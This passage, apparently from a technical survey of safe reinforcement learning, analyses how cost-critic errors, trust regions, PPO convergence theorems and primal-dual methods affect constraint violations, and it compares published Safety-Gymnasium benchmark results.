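The surrogate starts from J_C(π_k), the old policy's cost return, which on-policy algorithms measure by averaging over recent episodes. An error in this measurement shifts the effective limit by the same amount, so if the measurement is 7 too low, the algorithm enforces an effective limit of 32 instead of 25. The bound doesn't multiply this error by any power of 1/(1 − γ), but a smaller step doesn't reduce it.

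If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30 and a batch contains 20 episodes, the standard error of the mean cost is 30/√20 ≈ 6.7. Reducing it to 1 would take 900 episodes per update. Alternatively, the algorithm could aim below the cost limit by a safety margin. For 95% confidence in a single measurement, the margin would have to be about 11, so with a limit of 25 the algorithm would aim for a cost of 14.

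Off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience of earlier policies, often take the cost return from the critic instead. A uniform critic error then matters as well. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 26 and the critic predicts 24, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

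### Why optimisation favours underestimated costs

A critic whose errors average to zero can still mislead the policy, because the policy favors actions with low estimated costs. Suppose two actions have the same true cost, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The lower estimate is then too low by σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ on average. If σ is 10 unsafe steps, the average underestimate is 5.6 steps with two actions and about 15 with ten actions of equal true cost.

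The effect is strongest when the two actions have nearly equal costs. If one action's true cost is two standard deviations higher than the other's, the minimum is too low by only 0.05, because noise seldom changes which action has the lower estimate.

Constrained algorithms rarely minimise cost alone, but the same selection occurs in a milder form when they maximise reward minus a multiple of cost. Among actions with similar rewards, they tend to select those whose costs the critic underestimates. If the multiplier is zero, cost errors don't affect the choice, so the selection is strongest when cost is near or above the limit.

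How long the resulting error lasts depends on how the critic learns. In Q-learning, the target for one state includes the lowest estimated cost in the next state, so the underestimate becomes part of the training data and later estimates build on it. A critic that predicts the average cost of what the policy did has no such minimum in its target.

### MICE and the evidence for underestimation

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that underestimated costs are a key cause of constrained methods' violations during training. They trained CPO and the PID version of the Lagrangian method, and compared the critics' predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. For both methods, the predictions were consistently and significantly too low in several environments.

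To correct the critic's error, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation) stores compressed versions of the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates an extra cost that is higher the closer they are. It multiplies this extra cost by a weight β and adds the result to the real cost. β rises when the critic's predictions are below the measured costs and falls when they are above.

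Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. MICE violated the cost limit much less than the methods it was built on, while earning similar or higher rewards on most tasks. On the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The critic's bias also moved close to zero.

The MICE paper also tested constants of 3, 5 and 15 in place of the memory-based cost. All three earned less reward, and the constant 5 led to more violations than the constant 3. A larger constant need not make the agent more cautious, because a constant added everywhere cancels out of centred advantages and so gives the policy no information about which states to avoid. MICE's correction is useful because it varies between states.

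The accompanying theorem is CPO's cost bound with the limit d lowered by I, the expected discounted sum of the weighted extra costs under the new policy. Gao and colleagues present this as a tighter bound than CPO's, a claim that needs three qualifications.

- The proof uses the true cost advantages, so it assumes away the critic error that MICE is meant to correct.
- The optimisation problem counts the extra costs in states that the old policy visits, but the proof replaces these with the new policy's visits without adding an error term. A correct version would define I with the old policy's visits.
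- The formula for β includes a factor of γⁿ at the critic's nth update, which at γ = 0.99 is below 0.01 after 460 updates. This makes the critic converge to the true costs, but it also makes I fade away.

Once I is corrected, the theorem provides only a temporary safety margin, much like the one Achiam and colleagues get from cost shaping. Both methods penalize the agent for being close to danger. Part of MICE's success may therefore come from this margin rather than a more accurate critic.

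### Selection or lag?

Gao and colleagues attribute the underestimation to selection. They begin with the minimum in Q-learning's target, then adapt an argument from TD3, an algorithm that learns from reward alone. If a policy follows a noisy critic that evaluates actions, and the critic's cost estimates aren't too high to begin with, the critic will underestimate the cost of the actions the policy moves towards.

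This doesn't fit the on-policy methods they measured very well. MICE's pseudocode and CPO both use a critic that predicts the cost of a state, with no action as input and no minimum over actions in the target. Selection can still make the surrogate too low for one update, because the policy moves towards actions that appeared to have low costs in the current batch. But the next batch comes from the new policy, so it contains the real costs of those actions.

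A simpler explanation is that the critic lags behind the policy. Critics are commonly trained to match the GAE advantage plus their own prediction. At γ = 0.99 and μ = 0.95, the settings in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even a perfect fit to this target would leave 83% of an error that is the same in every state. If every state's expected cost rises by 2 per update, the critic's predictions end up about 10 too low. Once the costs level off, this error shrinks below 2 within ten updates. A new network also tends to start with predictions near zero, which is too low wherever costs are positive.

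If selection explains the bias, the critic's estimates should be too low whenever the policy is being updated to reduce cost. If lag explains it, they should be too low while costs are rising and too high while costs are falling, apart from the effect of the starting values. Gao and colleagues plot the bias against training time, but plotting it against the recent change in cost would better distinguish the two explanations.

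One of Gao and colleagues' comparisons does support lag, or at least an error common to all critics, as the cause of the underestimation. They trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction, reversing TD3's method of using the lower of two value predictions. If the critics' errors were independent, this should remove most of the selection effect, but it only reduced the underestimation. Gao and colleagues attribute this to slow adaptation of the networks, which leaves the two critics correlated. Two critics that lag behind the same policy would show the same pattern.

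Pessimistic estimates are a sensible remedy if the bias comes from selection, but if it comes from lag, it may be enough to train the critic on complete episode costs or for more steps per batch. We can't tell from MICE's results which explanation is right, because MICE adjusts β to the measured bias and so corrects for either.

A lagging critic could still be dangerous. It is furthest behind when the policy has just learned a new behaviour with a high constraint cost, and its error will be larger in the states involved than elsewhere. Because the error is uneven across states, it changes the surrogate.

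### Critics that overestimate on purpose

The selection argument applies better to off-policy methods. Wu and colleagues studied a Lagrangian version of SAC, a popular algorithm that trains its critics on stored experience. The cost critic evaluates actions, the policy moves towards actions with low estimates, and the critic's predictions for those actions are used in its next training target. This critic severely underestimated the cost compared with averages over 100 test episodes, and the policies often broke the limit.

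Their method, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), trains several cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights. It then uses an upper confidence estimate:

mean prediction + k · standard deviation of the predictions.

Suppose four critics predict costs of 16, 20, 24 and 28, and the algorithm estimates the cost as the mean plus k standard deviations. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 4.5. With k = 0.5, the estimate is 24.2, just within a limit of 25. With k = 2, it is 30.9, and the algorithm has to reduce the cost.

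If this estimate is never below the true cost, every policy that satisfies the estimated constraint also satisfies the real one, but no theorem shows that this condition holds. The spread measures how much the critics' estimates differ, which is a reasonable guide to how little data they were trained on. If they all give the same estimate and it is too low, the spread is zero and adds no margin. Wu and colleagues observed a similar problem on a task in which a robot presses buttons among obstacles. Early in training, the upper estimate was not above the true cost, which they attribute to costs being too rare for the critics to learn.

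The margin helps in practice. Without it (k = 0), CAL violated the limit significantly more often, and on two tasks it never settled on a safe policy. A large k can reduce reward, because it rules out some safe policies. CAL therefore adds a squared penalty that steadies the policy near the limit. The stored data then come from similar policies, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the margin shrinks. This is desirable if the estimates are accurate, but it also removes the protection against an error the critics share.

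The problem is harder when no new data can be collected. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, learn from a fixed dataset and also train their cost critic to be pessimistic. Their theorem, which covers small tabular problems, bounds the constraint violation by the critic's evaluation error plus a term that shrinks as training continues. Only a larger dataset, not longer training, reduces the evaluation error.

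### Keeping away from the limit

Another approach is to make the update depend less on an accurate critic. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) demonstrates the problem with a small example. A point starts at the centre of a plane and takes ten steps, each up to 0.2 in either direction plus some noise. Its distance from the centre is both its reward and its cost, so any gain in reward raises the cost equally, and the total cost is limited to 2.

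*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, which introduced LBPO, compared it on this task with CPO and with SDDPG, an earlier method that projects the policy onto a set it estimates to be safe. Each algorithm trained for 100 epochs, with varying numbers of samples for fitting the cost critic. With fewer samples, violations increased quickly for CPO and SDDPG, while LBPO was less sensitive.

LBPO starts from the condition that, in every state, the new policy's action raises the expected cost by at most (1 − γ) times the remaining slack, compared with the old policy's action. If this holds everywhere, the new policy stays within the limit however far it has moved, because the allowed increases add up to at most the slack. If the critic's action values are wrong by up to e, the cost can exceed the limit by at most 2e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of one unsafe step allows an excess of 200. This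 is far below the 2,800 for CPO's bound, but still too large to be useful.

LBPO doesn't enforce the condition in every state, however. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the loss, with strength β, and takes a trust-region step based on the gradient at the old policy. At that point, the barrier has the same gradient as a cost penalty with weight

β / [ (1 − γ) · slack ].

With LBPO's β of 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.03 when the slack is 15, 0.5 when it is 1 and 5 when it is 0.1. So LBPO always gives up some reward to reduce cost, and gives up more closer to the limit. CPO ignores cost until its surrogate predicts a violation, and may then use all the slack. If the critic slightly underestimates cost, CPO crosses the limit at once, while LBPO is usually still some way from it. The robustness in the example probably comes from this distance, since the linearised step doesn't preserve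 the guarantee.

### Advantages near the end of an episode

Even when the critic is fixed, the estimation formula can change how much the critic's errors matter. GAE is a weighted average of estimates that look different numbers of steps ahead. It gives weight (1 − μ)μᵏ to the estimate that uses k steps of real costs beyond the first before switching to the critic's prediction. Near the end of an episode, the longer estimates don't exist. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt et al., 2026) shows that the usual code moves all of their weight onto the longest one available.

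With μ = 0.95 and 100 steps left, the longest estimate has less than 1% of the weight, but it has 38% with 20 steps left and 81% with 5. Döring and colleagues rescale the weights of the available estimates to add up to 1, which gives the longest one 18% when 5 steps are left. They tested the change on a simulated lunar lander, where the last actions before touchdown are crucial. With 20 random seeds and otherwise default settings, PPO learned substantially faster when they rescaled the weights according to when the episode actually ended, but rescaling for a fixed length of 1,000 steps made little difference.

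The lander had no cost constraint, and rescaling might not help when there is one. The longest estimate uses the most real data and depends least on the critic, so it is noisy but less biased. Rescaling gives the critic more influence just before the end of an episode, when the cost occurs if a failure ends the episode. This would reduce noise in the cost advantages if the critic were accurate, but make them worse if it underestimated the danger. More training wouldn't necessarily fix this. Döring and colleagues' convergence theorem for PPO contains a critic-bias term that doesn't shrink as the number of updates grows.

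## Which guarantees hold over a whole training run?

When the bound on each update is too loose to rule anything out, a theorem about the whole run may be more useful. Such theorems exist for PPO and for several constrained methods. They differ in which of the run's policies they cover, and the ones for PPO don't cover cost.

### PPO as policy gradient with reused data

Döring and colleagues analyze PPO without using its connection with trust regions. In their account, the first step of each update is an ordinary policy-gradient step, because the gradient of PPO's loss at the old policy is the gradient of the return. The later steps reuse the same batch, so their gradients are biased. The bias is at most a constant R times the distance the parameters have moved from the old policy.

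Suppose training uses C batches and takes K steps of size η on each. With exact gradients, and in a slightly loosened form, their theorem is

smallest ‖∇J‖² in the run ≤ 2Δ/(ηCK) + η²K²R²G²/3,

where Δ is the initial gap to the best possible return and G is an upper limit on the length of a gradient. The first term shrinks as training goes on, and the second is the price of reusing data. For a fixed number of batches, only the product ηK matters, so PPO can make up for a small step size by taking more steps on each batch. If the step size is already ideal, reuse may not help.

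The theorem for sampled data adds terms for clipping, batch noise and the critic. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a sufficiently small step size, and advantage estimates whose bias is at most e everywhere. It also assumes that the score, which is the gradient of an action's log-probability, has length at most Π and changes smoothly with the parameters. The critic's term in the bound on ‖∇J‖² is then 12T²Π²e², where T is the episode length. The gradient can't be longer than TΠ times the largest advantage, so if the bias is 1% of the largest advantage, the critic's term keeps the bound on ‖∇J‖ from falling below about 3.5% of the longest possible gradient. This is mild compared with the critic's effect on CPO's bound.

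The small steps also keep the policies close. K steps move the parameters by at most ηKG. If the score changes by at most S per unit of distance, the KL from the old policy to the new one is at most ½S(ηKG)² in every state. The divergence condition therefore holds in this analysis because the steps are small. Clipping only adds an error, which grows as the clipping range narrows.

### Clipping, critic and data reuse together

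Döring and colleagues take the critic's accuracy as given, whereas Su, Liu and colleagues model how the critic learns in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026). The critic's errors bias the policy's updates, and each change in the policy changes the values that the critic is trained to estimate. Their theorem bounds the squared gradient of the return and the squared distance between the critic's parameters and the best ones for the current policy, each averaged over all the steps of a run.

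The feedback multiplies the errors by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is proportional to the square of the policy's step size divided by the critic's. The theorem requires ρ to be below 1, so the critic must learn fast enough to keep up with the policy. If GAE's weighting parameter is 1, advantages come from complete returns and ρ is zero. The critic then only supplies a baseline, whose effect on the true policy gradient averages to zero.

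Even with a good critic, the bound has a floor with three parts. One comes from reusing a finite batch and shrinks as the batch grows. The other two come from the policy's drift during the update and from clipping. With H steps per episode, a clipping width w and an average KL of at most κ, these two contribute

32κ · [ (1 + √H)² + (1 + 1/w)² ]

times the square of the largest score and the largest advantage. The squared gradient itself can't exceed that square, so the bound is informative only if the expression is below 1. For H = 100 and w = 0.2, κ would have to be below 2 · 10⁻⁴. At CPO's usual radius of 0.01, the floor is 50 times the largest possible value.

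Narrowing the clipping range raises this bound, as in the other analysis. Su and colleagues point out that a smaller range is therefore not automatically more conservative, but they don't claim that the actual error grows in the same way.

The floor can be removed by shrinking the policy's step size in proportion to T^(−3/5), where T is now the total number of steps, and the critic's in proportion to T^(−2/5). The KL limit must also shrink at least as fast as T^(−2/5), while the batches grow. Both averages then fall at the rate T^(−2/5). Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many steps and 11 times as many fresh episodes.

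The theorem assumes that the KL limit holds at every step within an update. Clipping doesn't enforce this limit, but small steps can. Su and colleagues use a certificate of the form κ ≤ D·K²·η², where D is a constant. With K fixed, the shrinking step size η keeps the KL divergence well below the limit. A run with PPO's usual fixed step size doesn't have this guarantee.

Two other assumptions rule out common practices. The advantages must be raw, but many implementations rescale them. Every action must keep a minimum probability in every relevant state, which rules out a policy that never takes an unsafe action, such as driving down the stairs.

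### A small gradient is not a safe policy

Döring and colleagues bound the smallest gradient in a run, so at least one policy was close to a stationary point, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. The average in the other theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from the run, and neither theorem gives a guarantee for the final policy.

A small gradient also doesn't imply a high return. Suppose a robot earns 1 for choosing the right door and 0 for the wrong one, and it chooses the right one with probability 0.01. The gradient with respect to the log-odds is 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01, so the policy is almost stationary, although its expected return is 0.01 out of a possible 1.

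Training can produce such policies even from a good initial model. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the initial model needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal response. Policy gradient then makes optimal responses exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, and a KL penalty towards the initial model doesn't prevent it. Periodically resetting the reference to the most recent policy does help, because the algorithm can then use a strong penalty and still move far from the initial model over many resets. For a variant of PPO with these resets, Huang and colleagues find that clipping mainly limits the noise from large likelihood ratios and doesn't directly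 speed up optimisation.

Neither PPO theorem includes cost. For example, if all the warehouse robot's parcels are inside the zone, a policy that almost always enters and takes the long aisle has a reward gradient close to zero and a cost return close to 125. One could apply the theorems to reward minus λ times cost with λ fixed, but a stationary policy for that objective can still have any cost. PPO-Lagrangian also changes λ during training, which changes the objective, and neither theorem covers a changing objective.

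### CRPO

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) avoids multipliers by working on one objective at a time. At each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost return. If the estimate is at most the limit plus a tolerance, the algorithm saves the policy in a list and takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost. At the end, it returns a policy drawn at random from the list.

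The steps may come from any policy optimiser, including PPO, but the proofs use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient by the curvature of the KL divergence. If the policy is a table of action probabilities, this step multiplies each probability by an exponential of the action's estimated value, much like the formula for the ideal policy in FOCOPS, so no curvature matrix is necessary.

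For such tables, Xu and colleagues prove that the returned policy's expected shortfall in reward and its expected excess cost are both at most of order

√(number of states × number of actions) / [ (1 − γ)^1.5 · √T ].

With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, this is 20,000/√T, leaving out constants. Reducing it to 1 takes 400 million updates, and the theorem also requires about T steps of critic training per update.

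The cost guarantee holds for every policy on the list, although people usually describe it as an average guarantee. Only the reward guarantee needs the average. Each policy on the list has passed the cost check, so its true cost exceeds the limit by at most the tolerance plus the error of its estimate. A user could therefore pick the one with the highest estimated reward and keep the same cost bound. The robot has also run the policies that failed the check, and they have no such bound.

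The critic's accuracy is crucial because CRPO estimates the cost return from the critic's predictions, so errors in those predictions shift the effective cost limit. These errors also affect the direction of each step and whether it aims to increase reward or reduce cost.

The theorem for neural networks shows that this error may shrink slowly as the network gets wider. It covers networks with one hidden layer of m units and contains a term proportional to m^(−1/8) / (1 − γ)^2.5, which longer training doesn't reduce. Halving this term takes 256 times as many units. At γ = 0.99, reducing it to 1 would take 10⁴⁰ units, again leaving out constants. The tolerance in the cost check also includes a term that grows with m, so a wider network needs a longer run.

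### Averages in which violations cancel

Primal-dual methods update the policy and a cost multiplier together, as PPO-Lagrangian does. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, analyse a version called NPG-PD, which takes natural-gradient steps on the policy. They assume that some policy is within the limit by a margin ξ. For tables of action probabilities, the average shortfall in reward over T updates is at most

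7 / [ (1 − γ)² · √T ],

and the average excess cost has a bound of the same form with 2/ξ + 4ξ in place of 7. These bounds don't depend on the number of states. At γ = 0.99 the reward bound is 70,000/√T. It takes 490,000 updates to fall below 100, the largest possible return for rewards of at most 1 per step, and almost 5 billion to reach 1.

Because the proof caps the multiplier, it can't rely on the multiplier as a running total of violations, so it bounds them with a different argument. A policy that exceeds the limit by v can earn at most λ*·v more than the best safe policy, where λ* is the multiplier that P3O's penalty weight had to exceed. Suppose the analysis shows that the shortfall in reward plus M·v is at most some small number x, where M is the cap. Then (M − λ*)·v ≤ x, and if M is at least twice λ*, the excess v is at most 2x/M. The cap therefore has to be large enough, and Ding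 and colleagues calculate a large enough value from the margin ξ.

The cost theorem averages the violations first and only then replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose the costs of successive policies alternate between 35 and 15, with a limit of 25:

| How violations are combined | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average first, as in the theorem | (10 − 10)/2 | 0 |
| Count only the excesses, then average | (10 + 0)/2 | 5 |
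| Take the worst policy | max(10, −10) | 10 |

The run has zero violation by the theorem's measure, however long it lasts, even though half its policies exceed the limit by 10. If each policy operates for a day among people, staying under the limit one day does not protect those at risk the next.

The average does describe the mixture policy, which draws one of the run's policies for each trip. In a small problem, one can also convert the mixture into a single policy with the same expected cost by averaging how often the policies visit each state and take each action. For example, the warehouse robot's original policy has a cost of 10, reaches the fork with probability 0.2 and takes the long aisle on 5% of trips. The proposal has a cost of 30, reaches the fork with probability 0.4 and takes the long aisle on 20% of trips. The averages are 0.3 for the fork and 12.5% for the long aisle, so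 the combined policy reaches the fork with probability 0.3 and then takes the long aisle with probability 0.125/0.3 ≈ 0.42. Its cost is 20, the average of the two costs, whereas averaging the action probabilities directly would give a cost of 18.75.

The method in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) returns a policy of this kind. The conversion removes the need to store every policy and draw one at random, but it requires visit frequencies for every state. Averaging neural network parameters doesn't have the same effect.

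Ding and colleagues also extend their bounds to policies that can't represent every choice of action probabilities, but the extended bounds include an error that doesn't vanish. Their violation bound still falls as 1/√T. Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with an earlier analysis of the primal-dual method that gave a rate of only T^(−1/4), so the advantage they found for CRPO no longer holds.

The same approach has been extended to language models, at least in theory. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace measured rewards and costs with human judgements. People compare pairs of conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also judge whether a single conversation is harmful, because updating the multiplier requires knowing whether the policy is over the limit. The guarantees assume finitely many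 states and a policy that can assign any action probabilities in each state, which is far from a real language model.

### Guarantees for the final policy

A guarantee for the final policy requires the oscillations to die out. A second 2023 paper from the same line of research, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, achieves this by regularisation. Their method RPG-PD rewards the policy for keeping its choices random and makes the multiplier leak:

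λ ← (1 − ητ)·λ + η·(J_C − d),

with λ kept within a fixed range. Here η is the step size and τ is the strength of the regularisation.

The robot model from the discussion of PPO-Lagrangian shows the effect of the leak alone. In that model, each update changes the cost by 10 · (1 − λ), η is 0.02, and without the leak the cost keeps swinging around the limit of 25. With τ = 5, the multiplier loses a tenth of its value at each update. The cost then peaks at 47.9, peaks again at 38.7, and settles at 30. The first peak is as high as it was without the leak, which a last-iterate guarantee permits. The final cost is 5 over the limit because λ can stay at 1 only if the cost exceeds the limit by τλ to offset the leak. The algorithm would need a target of 20 for the cost to settle at 25.

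A squared penalty leaves the same excess. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar leak of strength ω. It shows that if the multiplier always took its best value, the regularised problem would be the original one with a squared penalty of weight 1/(2ω) on violations.

An accurate result therefore needs weak regularisation, which damps the oscillations slowly. To bring both errors down to ε, Ding and colleagues choose τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁴, and need about ε⁻⁶ updates. If the algorithm is given a limit slightly below the real one, the policies late in the run don't violate the real limit at all.

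Their other method, OPG-PD, computes each update from a predicted next policy and multiplier, which damps the oscillations without regularisation. It needs only about log²(1/ε) updates, but the constant depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues warn that it may be unbounded. The theorem also assumes that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that an episode can start in any state.

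Lu and colleagues drop the requirement on starting states and allow several constraints. For each multiplier, their algorithm improves the policy on the combined reward plus a bonus for randomness. It then updates the multiplier, which also leaks. One policy step per multiplier gives a rate of about ε⁻³·⁵ if the first policy is accurate enough. Two steps give about ε⁻²·⁷⁵ and three give about ε⁻²·³⁷⁵, with the rate approaching ε⁻² as the number of steps grows. At the end, the algorithm does a further round of optimisation with the final multiplier and returns the resulting policy rather than the last one from the run.

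| Method | Updates for error ε | Increase when ε halves | Policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | ε⁻² | 4 times | Average over the run |
| RPG-PD | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times | Final |
| OPG-PD | log²(1/ε) | Small, but with possibly unbounded constants | Final |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | ε⁻³·⁵ | 11 times | Final |
| Lu and colleagues, policy problem solved accurately each time | ε⁻² | 4 times | Final |

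The table omits logarithmic factors except for OPG-PD. All five rates are for policies stored as tables of action probabilities, with exact values and gradients. Some extend to policies that are log-linear in fixed features, but only if the features describe the values extremely well. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the squared approximation error must be at most of order ε⁴ for their method and ε⁸ for RPG-PD. For ε = 0.1, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸.

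Robots usually have continuous states and actions. Montenegro and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence in that setting with several constraints, assuming gradient domination, which means that a policy with a small gradient must be close to optimal. The door example and the construction by Huang and colleagues show how limiting this assumption can be, because the constant that links the gradient to the return may be exponentially large along the path of training.

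Montenegro and colleagues also give conditions under which a cost guarantee for a random policy still holds after the randomness is switched off. Policies need randomness to explore during training, but engineers often remove it before deployment. This changes the policy, and other guarantees don't cover the change. They report that another method, which learns a deterministic policy from the start, needs on the order of ε⁻¹⁸ samples, so halving its error takes 262,144 times as much data.

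### Safety throughout the run

Under a last-iterate theorem, training can still violate the cost limits any number of times before the final policy. Li and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs is within the limits. The reward shortfall of the returned policy still falls as 1/√T, where T is now the number of episodes. Their algorithm handles several rewards and combines them according to the user's preferences.

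It is optimistic about rewards, which encourages exploration, and pessimistic about costs. For example, the warehouse robot's cost per trip lies between 0 and 125, so by Hoeffding's inequality the true mean is at most 15.3 above the average of 100 trips, with 95% confidence. A policy with a measured cost of 10 could then have a true cost of 25.3, so the robot may not use it under a limit of 25. After 200 trips the margin is 10.8 and the policy is allowed. But the robot can't make those trips with a policy it isn't yet allowed to use, so the data must come from other policies that visit the same places.

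Li and colleagues therefore assume that the learner starts with a strictly safe policy and knows its costs. They suggest that a self-driving car could start with a cautious rule-based controller. If the starting policy's costs are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them without violating the constraints. If no safe policy is known, a preliminary phase has to find one, and the total violation over the run is then bounded by a constant instead of zero. These results apply to finite sets of states and actions and episodes of fixed length. The guarantee concerns expected costs, even in the version that limits the cost of a single time step.

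### Safe steps from gradients alone

Per-update safety doesn't require trust regions or tables. It can also come from a limit on how sharply the cost return curves as the parameters change. If b is the gradient of the cost return and its curvature is at most L in every direction, then for any change x in the parameters

J_C(new) ≤ J_C(old) + bᵀx + ½L‖x‖².

A step is therefore safe if ‖b‖·‖x‖ + ½L‖x‖² is no larger than the remaining slack. This bound applies directly to the true cost return, so it requires no surrogate or separate divergence limit.

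Safe policy gradients, which Papini, Pirotta and Restelli developed in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), apply this idea to reward. Suppose the estimated gradient ĝ is off by at most e. A step in its direction with step size (1 − e/‖ĝ‖)/L then raises the return by at least

(‖ĝ‖ − e)² / (2L).

The return never falls as long as e is smaller than ‖ĝ‖, and the algorithm can ensure this with high probability by collecting a large enough batch. The gradient shrinks as the policy nears a stationary point, and each time it halves, the algorithm needs four times as much data. The trust-region update lost this guarantee of monotonic improvement. However, the guarantee covers only a single return, so the reward must penalize any danger.

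Log-barrier methods protect a separate cost. Usmanova and colleagues use them for general safe optimisation, and Ni and Kamgarpour for constrained reinforcement learning. The algorithm maximises

J(π) + h · ln(d − J_C(π)),

where h is a small weight. It also chooses each step so that the slack shrinks by at most half, for instance. The slack then never reaches zero, provided that the first policy is safe.

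The barrier acts like a cost multiplier of h/slack. At the optimum this equals λ*, so the final policy stays h/λ* inside the limit and gives up about h in reward. To lose only a little reward, the robot must operate close to the limit, where it needs very accurate estimates. Its original policy has a cost variance of 775 per trip, so measuring a slack of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 takes 775/0.25 = 3,100 trips. Measuring half that slack with half the standard error takes 12,400. This helps explain the ε⁻⁶ sample count in Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem.

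The steps are also small. For a tabular softmax policy with costs of at most 1 per step, a standard worst-case value of L is 8/(1 − γ)³, which is 8 million at γ = 0.99. A slack of 15 then allows a step of length at most 0.002, even if the gradient term is zero. Raising the probability of entering the zone from 0.2 to 0.4 would take at least 350 such updates. The first would have a KL of about 6 · 10⁻⁷ at the gate, close to the radius at which CPO's bound permitted an excess of 1. In this example, gradient-based safety therefore requires steps about as small as those a tight trust region requires.

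The inequality doesn't depend on how the algorithm found x, so a PPO update would be just as safe if the implementation measured the total movement of the parameters and scaled it back to the permitted length. But for a deep network nobody knows a useful value of L, and with some common activation functions the cost return may have sharp corners, where no finite L exists.

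## How often do the different methods violate constraints in practice?

Of the commonly compared methods, CPO and C-TRPO have the strongest per-update theory, because trust-region proofs bound how far a single ideal update can exceed the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian has no such bound. Despite this difference, CPO and C-TRPO exceed their cost limits less than PPO-Lagrangian in some experiments and more in others, depending on the task, the robot and the code.

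### Two recent comparisons

*CSPO*, from June 2026, compares twelve methods on nine simulated robot tasks from the *Safety-Gymnasium* benchmark (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In the five locomotion tasks, such as Ant and Hopper, a robot earns reward for running but has to keep to a speed limit. In the four navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. In their 2025 test of C3PO, Milosevic and colleagues ran eight methods on eight tasks from the same benchmark, with the same training length, cost limit and number of seeds.

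The table covers four tasks that appear in both papers. Each cell gives the reward and then the cost at the end of training, with costs over the limit in bold. "PID" is the multiplier method by Stooke and colleagues.

| Method | Results from | Ant | Hopper | CarButton | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | *CSPO* | 3,134 / 24.3 | 607 / 22.6 | 0.5 / **25.8** | 21.8 / 22.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Milosevic and colleagues | 3,210 / **28.9** | 240 / **38.8** | 0.3 / **39.2** | 9.4 / 22.5 |
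| PID | *CSPO* | 3,190 / **25.3** | 1,579 / 21.4 | −1.4 / **32.7** | 6.4 / **25.1** |
| PID | Milosevic and colleagues | 3,205 / **26.2** | 1,657 / 18.6 | −1.2 / 23.8 | 6.1 / 21.8 |
| CPO | *CSPO* | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,639 / **28.1** | 0.9 / **33.3** | 22.6 / **26.9** |
| CPO | Milosevic and colleagues | 3,106 / **25.1** | 1,696 / **25.7** | 1.1 / **33.5** | 20.4 / **28.2** |
| C-TRPO | *CSPO* | 3,043 / 18.0 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 0.7 / **34.8** | 19.3 / 24.8 |
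| C-TRPO | Milosevic and colleagues | 3,019 / 13.2 | 1,621 / 17.7 | 1.1 / **34.0** | 19.3 / 23.3 |
| CSPO | *CSPO* | 3,232 / 24.5 | 1,692 / 7.1 | 0.7 / 23.4 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| C3PO | Milosevic and colleagues | 3,043 / 15.0 | 1,674 / 9.9 | 2.3 / **53.4** | 23.8 / **37.9** |
| P3O | Milosevic and colleagues | 3,122 / 21.2 | 1,633 / 14.6 | 0.2 / **40.9** | 5.7 / 17.1 |
| PPO, no constraint | Milosevic and colleagues | 5,402 / **887** | 1,810 / **435** | 18.2 / **378** | 26.6 / **50.7** |

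All the constrained methods removed most of PPO's excess cost on Ant, Hopper and CarButton. Their ranking depends on the measure. Across the eight tasks in the 2025 paper, CPO exceeded the limit on five and PPO-Lagrangian on four, but CPO's average excess was 2.1 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 4.8, counting tasks within the limit as zero.

The two papers' results also differ on whether C-TRPO or PPO-Lagrangian is safer. In the 2025 results, C-TRPO has an average excess of 1.2, a quarter of PPO-Lagrangian's. Over the nine tasks in *CSPO*, C-TRPO's average excess is 1.9 and PPO-Lagrangian's is 1.0. The CSPO method met the limit on all nine.

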